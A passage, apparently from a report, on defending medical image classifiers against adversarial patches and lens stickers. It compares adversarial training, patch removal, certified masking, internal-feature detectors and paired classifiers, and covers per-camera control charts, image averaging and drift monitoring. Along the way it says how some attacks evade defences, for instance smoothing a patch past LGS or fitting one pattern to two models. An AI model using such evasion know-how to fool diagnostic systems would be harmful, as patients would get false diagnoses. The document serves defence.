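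Retraining worked less well against untargeted patterns. The drop to 46.7% on X-rays is less of an improvement than it appears, because the network was now labelling most X-rays normal when half of them showed pneumonia. On skin images, the most common wrong label changed from one round to the next, so each round may have fixed one weakness and left another.

Adversarial training relies on future attacks resembling the ones in the training set. Hirano and colleagues used faint, finely detailed patterns, which a lens would blur away. To prepare for a lens sticker, a company could use the blending formula to add simulated dots to its training images. It would have to add them to healthy and diseased images alike, or the classifier might learn to associate the dots with one diagnosis. Nobody appears to have published a test of this defence. It seems worth trying, because an attacker has far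 fewer patterns to choose from with a lens sticker than with a digital attack.

### Finding and removing the patch

A removal defence tries to detect a region that does not belong in the image, then blacks it out, smooths it or repaints it before the image reaches the classifier. This assumes that the patch stands out from its surroundings and that the classifier can label the image correctly without the part the patch covers.

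The broadest comparison of defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), covers programs that find people in photographs, not classifiers. It tests 11 defences against 94 kinds of patch, mostly meant to hide a person. The score is average precision, which rises when a program finds more of the people and raises fewer false alarms. Under attack and without a defence, the programs averaged 30.7 out of 100. The three best defences raised this to about 76, and the weakest to about 56. A supplement gives the effect on clean images separately.

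They also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels, taking 540 frames. Defences that had done well on digital images generally worked on the printed patches too. The main exception was PAD, one of the three best in the digital test, which fell behind many others because it mistook people for patches and removed them from the images. A similar program in an eye clinic might mistake a haemorrhage for a patch and remove it.

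Zheng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which substantially weakened several defences. LGS smooths any area where brightness changes abruptly, so the attackers got past it by making the patch smoother, which a lens would also do. PAD resisted the attacks well, apparently because it relies on a large, complex model that is hard to compute an attack against. Zmask and Jedi detect properties that a patch needs in order to work, such as unusually strong responses inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. This approach might work better against a lens sticker than searching for sharp edges.

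*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) filters the whole picture instead of cutting out one region. It replaces each pixel with a kind of weighted median of its neighbours, using windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. It then classifies many copies of the picture, each showing only one strip or block, and takes a vote. With four patches on everyday photographs, each covering 1% of the picture, it reached a robust accuracy of 46.3%, against 31.2% for the best of the three older systems tested. The paper gives its clean accuracy as 79.8% in this test but 85.1% in the test with a single patch. Accuracy on untouched pictures could not depend on how many patches an attacker uses, so the paper's "clean accuracy" is not comparable with clean accuracy elsewhere. The paper does not report an adaptive attack.

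The medical test of Filtered-ViT used natural image flaws instead of attacks. An ordinary vision transformer mistook a pacemaker on a chest X-ray for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. On a brain scan with a dark spot caused by magnetic distortion, the ordinary model falsely found small bleeds in 85% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 58%. Both of Filtered-ViT's error rates are still high, and it is unclear how many different images were tested.

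The filter would probably do little against a lens sticker. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a dot with a radius of one-tenth of the width extends about 22 pixels from its centre. The dot hardly changes the brightness across a 7-pixel window, so the median stays almost the same.

A company could reject any picture that seems to contain a patch instead of trying to repair it. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained detectors on one patch at a time. The best detectors recognised new pictures with the same patch about 99% of the time. On the nine patches a detector had not been trained on, the best average accuracy was 80% for one set of photographs and 77% for another, and random speckle lowered it by another five or six points. None of the patches was designed to avoid the detector. If a clinic's detector wrongly rejected 20% of clean pictures, it would turn away 200 of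 every 1,000 patients whose pictures had no patch.

The same study measured how speckle affects undefended classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of three of the ten.

| Classifier | Clean | With a patch | With a patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8% |

There is no column for noise alone, so these figures do not show how much of the last drop is due to the patch. But with impulse noise, the attack success rate on ResNet-50, apparently the share of pictures given the label the patch was meant to produce, rose from 7.0% to 30.3%. Noise alone would hardly favour that label. A defence tested only on sharp, clean pictures may therefore look better than it would in a clinic. The transformer's good results are limited evidence, because the patches were computed on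 ResNet-18 and two older networks, and none was designed to attack a transformer.

### Recognising an attack inside the network

Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors to find attacks from the values that a classifier computes just before its final answer, instead of from the picture itself. On retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, these detectors reached AUCs above 98%, meaning that they nearly always rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often stayed below 80%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks drawing the network's attention to parts of the medical images unrelated to the disease.

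However, those attacks aimed only to fool the classifier, and Ma and colleagues expected that others might be harder to detect. Yao, He and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, with attacks that brought most detectors' AUCs below 80% on medical images. An attack may therefore be easy to detect simply because it wasn't designed to avoid detection.

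Both studies computed new noise for each image. A sticker would have to fool the classifier and look normal to the detector on every patient, using only a few blurred dots. That is much harder, so a detector of this kind might work better against a sticker than against digital noise, though no published study has tested this.

### Masks that guarantee a label

Certified methods are meant to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides parts of the picture in turn, using masks large enough that at least one covers the whole patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the one before, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

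If a picture is a single row of six pixels and the patch is two pixels wide, then with s = 2 the masks must be three pixels wide. Three masks are enough, covering pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. Suppose the picture shows a healthy eye, and an attacker has put a patch on pixels 3 and 4 that produces the label "disease" whenever any of it is visible.

| Hidden pixels | Visible part of the patch | Label |
|---|---|---|
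| 1–3 | Pixel 4 | Disease |
| 3–5 | None | No disease |
| 4–6 | Pixel 3 | Disease |

The first round gives "disease" twice and "no disease" once. Because the mask over pixels 3–5 gave the minority label, the program keeps those pixels hidden and applies each of the three masks again on top. The patch stays hidden throughout, so all three results should be "no disease". The program accepts a minority label if all three results in this second round match it, so it returns "no disease".

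An attacker who knows the procedure might try to create a false minority result. Suppose a different patch on the same pixels produces "disease" only while pixels 1–3 are hidden. When the program adds the mask over pixels 3–5, the patch disappears and the label changes to "no disease". Because the results are no longer unanimous, the program discards the minority label and returns the majority label, which is correct.

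The guarantee holds for any picture that, before the attack, the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. One mask always removes the patch, so a wrong label can't be unanimous in either round. If the right label is in the minority, it always survives. In this tiny row, the masks over pixels 1–3 and 4–6 together hide everything, so the classifier would also have to label a blank row "no disease", but a pair of masks leaves much more of a real picture visible.

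PatchCleanser correctly labelled 83.9% of everyday photographs without patches. For 62.1% of the test pictures, it guaranteed the right label against any single square patch covering 2% of the picture, even if the attacker knew everything about the defence. Checking the guarantee requires the true label, so Xiang and colleagues can report a rate for a test set but can't confirm that the guarantee holds for a new patient's image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give several labels at once, as some chest X-ray software does.

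The masks are a problem when the correct label depends on a small detail. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that the original method could guarantee a correct label for almost no traffic signs, because a single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. They then trained the classifier on pictures with pairs of masks applied. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50.

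| Training | Clean, no masking | Clean, masking | Attacked, no masking | Attacked, masking | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 76.6% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| On masked pictures | 97.9% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The 85.7% was measured against digital attacks aimed at the undefended classifier, so the test did not include attackers who adapt to the defence. The guaranteed 60.0% covers those attackers too. Checking the guarantee took 666 runs of the classifier for each picture.

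A small lesion poses the same problem as the digits on a sign. If a mask hides the only haemorrhage, the retina looks healthy, so the program can't guarantee the label "disease". The label "healthy" should be easier to guarantee, because a healthy retina has no lesions to hide, although the classifier would have to learn not to mistake the masks for disease. Masking might therefore protect best against the eye surgeon in the 2018 paper, who wants healthy eyes to look diseased, and worst against the insurer.

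### What a blurred sticker does to these defences

The guarantee holds only if the patch leaves the rest of the picture untouched. The simulated stickers for the skin-cancer apps had 25 wide, overlapping dots, which would tint most of the frame. Only a mask covering the whole picture would remove them, so the proof doesn't apply, though the classifier might still give the right answer.

Large patches would be a problem for masking even if they were sharp. If the 2018 digital patches were round and 0.4 times as wide as the picture, they would be about 90 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks in a six-by-six grid would then have to be 112 pixels wide and cover a quarter of the picture. A pair could hide half of it, and few diagnoses would be correct with that much hidden. The guarantee could still apply to a small mark on the glass plate of a dermatoscope, because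 the mark would stay compact in the picture.

Removal methods also lose most of their effectiveness against a faint blur, because it has no clear outline to cut around. Neither training on simulated stickers nor a detector that reads the network's internal values needs an outline. The choice of network may matter too. In the sticker simulation by Oda and Takemoto, the smaller transformer resisted the most transferable dots much better than the other networks did on average.

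### Who pays for a safer classifier

In the traffic-sign test, the full defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to 93.7%. Even a much smaller loss would matter in screening. The clinic in the earlier example has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity. If a defence lowered both to 88%, the clinic would miss two more ill patients and wrongly flag 18 more healthy ones.

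The defence would cause extra errors at every clinic, but only clinics with a tampered camera would benefit. Even if it completely neutralised a patch that makes every label positive, it would reduce the total number of false alarms only if more than one camera in 45 had such a patch, and no patched medical camera is publicly known. Nothing would offset the extra missed cases, because such a patch causes no missed cases for the defence to prevent.

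If masking lowered accuracy on clean images, it would probably most affect patients whose disease shows in one small spot. The insurer would gain most from preventing the fraud. The company has a reason to hesitate over hardening its product, because trials of retinal software measure accuracy on ordinary patients and a hardened product could look worse than its competitors. Hirano and colleagues' retraining left clean accuracy unchanged, which is the best argument that the loss of accuracy is avoidable.

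### Comparing two unlike classifiers

A company could also leave its classifier as it is and run a second one on the same image. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, and a specialist can look at the image. This works only if a pattern that fools one classifier does not fool the other.

Suppose both classifiers have 90% sensitivity and specificity and make their mistakes independently. With a clean lens, they would disagree on 180 of the 1,000 patients. If a patch made one of them label everyone positive and left the other unaffected, they would disagree on 820. If the patch made both label everyone positive, they would never disagree. Real classifiers share some of their mistakes, for instance on patients with drusen, so they would disagree less often with a clean lens, but comparing them would also reveal fewer errors.

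A clinic without a specialist could refer only patients whom both classifiers flag. A patch that fooled one classifier would then gain the doctor little, because the other would still clear 810 of the 900 healthy patients. But with a clean lens, this rule would miss 19 of the 100 ill patients instead of 10. It would also make hiding disease easier, since an attacker would need to fool only one classifier.

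The evidence on transfer is mixed. The targeted patterns that Hirano and colleagues computed on one design had no effect on the others, which is ideal for a defence that compares models. But the blurred dots for the skin apps, which are closer to what a lens can produce, transferred well. In the tests by Kumar and Agarwal, patches made for three convolutional networks cut the accuracy of a fourth, VGG-16, from 78.3% to 46.5%, but lowered that of the ViT-B/16 transformer by less than three points. Pairing a convolutional network with a transformer therefore looks better than pairing two convolutional networks, though it is no guarantee, since the pathology pattern of Wang and colleagues transferred between the two types. Different pretraining and different training photographs should also help, as both reduced transfer in earlier experiments.

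An attacker who had copies of both classifiers could compute a single pattern to fool both. The company can make this harder by keeping the additional classifier on its own server and hiding its label from the clinic. A doctor who could see both labels could keep adjusting the sticker until the labels agreed.

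## Detecting a tampered device from its images and results

A company that runs its classifier on its own server receives pictures from many cameras and can compare each camera with the rest. A fixed pattern on one camera's lens changes the share of that camera's patients who are labelled positive and leaves the same faint image in all its pictures. Nobody appears to have tested either effect as a way to detect a deliberately patched medical camera, so the detection times given here for patches are calculations.

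### Counting positive labels

A control chart plots a number over time and marks the range within which it normally varies. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends such charts for medical classifiers, to separate everyday variation from changes that have a specific cause. Suppose a camera photographs 50 patients a day and the classifier usually labels 18% of them positive, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the normal rate:

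0.18 + 3 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 50) ≈ 0.34

The alarm therefore goes off on any day with 18 or more positive labels. The lower limit is just under 2%, so a day with no positive labels also sets it off.

| Camera | Positive labels expected per day | When the alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | By chance, about one day in 520 |
| Every label positive | 50 | First day |
| Half of the negative labels turned positive | 29 or 30 | Almost certainly the first day |
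| Rate raised from 18% to 24% | 12 | About one day in 26 |
| Every label negative | 0 | First day |

The 2018 scenario, in which every patient's image reads as diseased, is therefore the easiest version to catch. The company could catch it before evening, because a camera with an all-positive patch would label its first six patients positive. On a clean camera, six positive labels in a row would occur by chance about once in three years of working days.

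A weaker patch takes longer to detect. To raise the rate of positive labels from 18% to 24%, it has to change only about one in 14 negative labels to positive. The company would have to add up results over several days to detect this. The expected rise equals three standard errors after about 370 patients, or seven and a half days, and even then the count has only about an even chance of being over the limit.

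A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does this adding up continuously. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) used one to watch for a doubling of the odds of a positive label. At a normal rate of 18%, each positive label would add about 0.53 to the total and each negative label would subtract about 0.17. The total drifts downwards on a clean camera and upwards if the odds have doubled, which means a positive rate of about 31%. At 24%, however, the additions and subtractions almost cancel, so the chart would be slow to react. A company that worries about weak patches needs a second chart tuned to smaller changes.

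It can also chart the raw scores. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, preferred these to labels because a score can move a long way before it crosses the threshold. If patients' scores were normally distributed and a patch raised each by the same amount, the shift that takes the rate from 18% to 24% would reach three standard errors after about 210 patients, instead of the 370 needed when charting the rate.

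A chart more easily exposes a doctor who uses a patch only some of the time if that use is concentrated in a single day. A doctor who attaches an all-positive film for one whole day a week would set off the daily alarm that same day, but using it on three or four chosen patients a day would raise the positive rate only to about 24%.

This requires a separate chart for each camera. If a company pooled 50 such cameras and one had an all-positive patch, the overall rate would rise from 18% to 19.6%, which is below the daily limit of 20.3%. Each camera also needs its own normal rate, measured over a period when somebody has confirmed that the lens was clean. Otherwise, the normal rate would include the effect of any patch that was there from the first day.

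### Averaging the pictures

The second trace appears when software averages a camera's pictures pixel by pixel. Haemorrhages and blood vessels differ from patient to patient, so they blur together, but a mark on the lens stays in place. Suppose a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients, and the mark darkens the pixel by 0.02. The standard error of the average over n pictures is 0.2/√n.

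After 400 pictures, the standard error is 0.01, so the mark equals two standard errors. That is too little to distinguish it, because about 2,300 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 would differ by at least that much through chance alone. After 10,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.002 and the mark equals ten standard errors, too many to be plausibly due to chance. At one picture per patient, the camera would need 200 working days to take that many. A stronger mark shows much sooner. A black dot with an opacity of 0.2, the maximum in the simulated stickers for the skin-cancer apps, darkens a background of 0.5 by 0.1, which equals ten standard errors after 400 pictures.

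A dot as bright as the average retina would leave a pixel's average unchanged but reduce its variation between patients. By the blending formula, a dot with an opacity of 0.2 cuts that variation from 0.2 to 0.16. After 400 pictures, the drop is between five and six standard errors, assuming the variation is roughly normal. The software should therefore map the variation as well as the average.

The principle works for ordinary dirt, such as the dust specks that Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues found in retinal photographs. *Removal of Image Artifacts Due to Sensor Dust* reports that several pictures from one camera are enough to locate dust on its sensor reliably, even if the photographer has changed the settings. But sensor dust is easier to find than a wide blur.

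### Why one camera's average is not enough

Retinas resemble each other, so their average image shows a bright area around the optic disc and a dark one at the centre of vision. It also shows the uneven light of the flash. A faint, blurred mark could easily be missed among these features. Software can remove most of them by subtracting the average image taken by other cameras of the same model, treating left and right eyes separately. It must not align the retinas first, because that would smear the mark.

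Images from two cameras of the same model can still differ for harmless reasons. One clinic may have more patients with cataracts, which make pictures hazier, and the cameras themselves can differ slightly, as Bender and colleagues found with photoacoustic machines. Comparing a camera's pictures with its own earlier ones helps, because a factory flaw is present from the start, while an adversarial film affects pictures only after someone attaches it.

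If the doctor puts the film on the lens for only one picture in five, its average contrast falls from 0.02 to 0.004, and the software needs 25 times as many pictures to detect it. The software can detect the film more easily by averaging only the pictures with a positive label. In the 24% example, an all-positive film would be on the lens for about 7% of all patients but 30% of those with a positive label. The software can then compare this average with the average of the negative pictures from the same camera, which contains the same factory flaws but no film. Real disease will also account for some of the difference.

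### What sensor fingerprints add

Forensic scientists already use a fixed pattern to link photographs to cameras. Each pixel on a sensor is slightly more or less sensitive to light than its neighbours because of tiny manufacturing flaws. *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods* models a photograph as

I = I₀ + I₀·K + Θ

where I₀ is the ideal picture, K is the sensor's pattern of sensitivity and Θ is other noise. To estimate K, software removes the noise from each picture, subtracts the cleaned version from the original and combines what is left over from many pictures. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan identified the right camera out of nine for several thousand photographs without a mistake, although two of the cameras were the same model.

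This supports the idea that averaging can reveal a fixed pattern far too faint to see in one picture. But the standard method would probably discard a blurred lens pattern. According to *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* (2025), many fingerprint programs isolate fine-grained noise from the picture's structured content. A wide blur counts as content, so these programs subtract it.

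*Camera Fingerprint Extraction via Spatial Domain Averaged Frames* (2019) comes closer to what a clinic needs because it averages groups of video frames before removing the noise, and a lens pattern would show in those averages. The averaging is mainly meant to save computing time, and parts of the scene can leak into this fingerprint too.

Finding a fixed pattern does not show whether it comes from the lens or the sensor. *An Analysis of Optical Contributions to a Photo-Sensor's Ballistic Fingerprints* (2018) separated the two by taking the lenses off six small cameras and pairing the lenses with different sensors. Removing the lenses damaged three of the six sensors, so the method is risky for a clinic with only one camera.

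Camera fingerprints could be more useful after a clinic discovers a patch. *Algorithms and Methods for Individual Source Camera Identification* describes a method that groups a large database of pictures by the camera that took them. If the clinic's files do not record the camera's serial number, it might use this method to identify which patients to call back.

### What drift monitors have caught and missed

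Hospitals also watch for drift, a change over time in the images that reach a classifier. Published monitors test for any difference from a reference period, not for a particular pattern.

CheXstray compares the latest 30 days of X-rays with a reference period, using the data stored with each X-ray, a compressed description of the picture and the classifier's scores. Soin and colleagues tested it on a simulated year of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with changes much cruder than a few faint dots. When they mixed side views into a stream of front views, the classifier's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and CheXstray's similarity measure fell too. The similarity measure also fell when they added children's X-rays without any accompanying data.

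Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a drift monitor on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, covering the arrival of COVID-19. With an alarm threshold set without the later data, the monitor raised an alarm about 27 days after the state declared an emergency and gave no false alarms before the declaration. The delay arises largely because the monitor uses a 30-day window, which still contains mostly old images when a change begins. A camera used on 50 patients each working day would image nearly 1,000 patients in 27 days. However, a daily count of positive labels would immediately reveal a patch that makes every result positive.

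Checking the classifier's accuracy does not replace monitoring its images and scores. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, followed 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group through the first wave of COVID-19. The AUC hardly changed, while a monitor that used images and scores detected the shift, though late. A hospital that tracked only the AUC could also miss a patch that raises every score equally, because this leaves the AUC unchanged.

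*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compares ways of detecting changes in a set of 130,486 retinal images. The best method trains a network to tell new images from old ones. If the network does better than chance on images it has not seen, something has changed. After training on 1,000 images, the method detected a shift in image quality 81% of the time with 100 test images and every time with 500. A shift in the proportion of male and female patients, which is not visible in a retina, took 30,000 training images to detect 79% of the time. An obvious haze would presumably be detected about as easily as the shift in image quality, while a very faint pattern might be more like the shift in patients' sex.

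No drift study seems to have included a lens sticker, but Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested some similar changes in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including covering the centre and darkening the edges, and tested two monitors on samples of 200 pictures. The monitor that tracked the network's internal description of the image raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while the one that tracked only the classifier's raw scores did so in 52%.

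Neither monitor was better in every test. Badea and colleagues shifted all the raw scores for a disease by a fixed amount, as a pattern does to a linear classifier. On their two main networks, the internal monitor caught five of six such shifts and the score monitor caught three. On two other networks, the score monitor caught all four of the larger shifts and the internal monitor caught none. The internal monitor also raised an alarm every time they changed the internal description in ways that left every score the same. A company that wants to find lens patches should therefore run both monitors and treat an alarm as a reason to check the camera rather than as proof of harm.

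### Registries and hospital programmes

A few organisations now monitor classifiers in routine use. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) opened *Assess-AI*, a national registry that records the imaging equipment, protocol and software version behind each result. It checks the classifier's output against radiologists' reports and compares each site with similar ones. ACR (2026) announced the publication of its technical framework. Participation was small at first. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join.

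Searching for a patched camera requires comparing results from similar sites, which works only if the registry breaks those results down by device. Comparing labels with specialists' reports would work less well for autonomous retinal screening, where most pictures have no such report.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 programs of its own with weekly control charts. Staff get an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting leaves its usual range. The charts have exposed mundane faults. One program stopped receiving images because somebody had renamed a type of scan, and a burst of activity in another came from a new user opening the wrong results. Most of these programs outline organs or process images, so they have no rate of positive results to chart.

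In a British project, Luis and colleagues used CUSUM charts to track positive labels from two commercial products, which they ran on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. They adjusted the expected rate of positive labels for each patient's age and sex. At one trust, the charts signalled a change for three findings by one product and one finding by the other. Some of these signals may be false alarms, because the team used many charts without correcting for the number of charts.

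The team could not analyse the other trust's labels because the system deleted its raw data after 30 days. A clinic with the same rule could never average 10,000 pictures from one camera, and the early evidence might be gone by the time it noticed a weak patch.

### False alarms and selected claims

One false alarm in 520 working days is tolerable for a single clinic, but a company with 1,000 cameras would get about two every day. The company could raise the limit to four standard errors and still catch an all-positive patch on the first day, though it would take longer to detect weak patches.

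A change in the patients can cause alarms that are not due to chance. If a clinic starts to screen people who have missed their appointments for years, the share with disease might rise from 10% to 20%. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity would then correctly flag more people, raising its positive rate from 18% to 26%. Adjusting for age and sex would account for only part of this rise. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses how to tell a change in how common a disease is from a change in how a device takes images. According to Badea and colleagues, it combines the classifier's scores with a general description of the images. More disease should change the images of the additional ill patients, whereas a film changes everyone's.

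New equipment or working habits can also set off an alarm. At Massachusetts General, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40% in 2020, and the classifier became worse at recognising enlarged hearts, since hearts look bigger in that view. The stored data showed the change in view that explained the decline. A lens patch changes the images and scores but not the stored settings, so an alarm that those settings don't explain is more suspicious.

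*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that recalibrates a classifier after a scanner or software change without needing correct diagnoses. On a camera with an adversarial patch, this might cancel much of a constant shift in the scores and so prevent the alarm from going off. A company that recalibrates automatically should therefore keep charting the scores from before recalibration.

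Insurers are in a worse position than the company because they see only the patients for whom a doctor submits a claim. The dermatologist in the earlier example would send only positive pictures whether or not the camera had a patch, so the positive rate would not reveal one. Averaging the pictures still works, since selecting them does not remove the mark. With 200 pictures a year and the same variation as before, a dot that darkens the image by 0.1 would shift the average by seven standard errors, but a dot that darkens it by 0.02 would shift it by only 1.4. The insurer could also compare how often pathologists find cancer in the moles that each dermatologist removes, because a film on the camera does not affect the tissue.

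### After an alarm

The cheapest first step is to have a specialist re-read a sample of the images. Suppose the positive rate has risen to 24%. If the rise is because more patients are ill, about 66% of those flagged should have the disease. If a patch has turned healthy patients' labels positive at random, about 38% should. In a sample of 50 flagged images, about 33 patients would be ill in the first case and 19 in the second, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The specialist should work outside the clinic and not see the labels, since people tend to defer to software. At one of the two NHS trusts, readers agreed with the classifier more often as the weeks went by.

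The sample should include pictures with negative labels too, because a patch might be hiding disease. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists routinely read a random selection of the X-rays that software has labelled normal, and warns that waiting for incident reports is probably not enough. In the example of 1,000 patients, a sample of 50 pictures labelled negative would normally include fewer than one ill patient, but would include about five if a patch were making every label negative.

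If the re-reading does not explain the alarm, the clinic should take the camera out of use before anyone wipes the lens, and have someone from outside photograph a test target with it. Patients who are still waiting can use another camera, which must be one that the same person could not have tampered with. The clinic could also invite back some recently flagged patients to be photographed with the second camera. A clean camera would clear about 16 of 20 if the first had an all-positive patch, whereas most should stay positive if the original labels were sound.

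Meanwhile, the company can rule out a change of threshold or software. If the cause turns out to be a film, the clinic has to trace at least the 370 patients it took to raise the alarm, and probably more.
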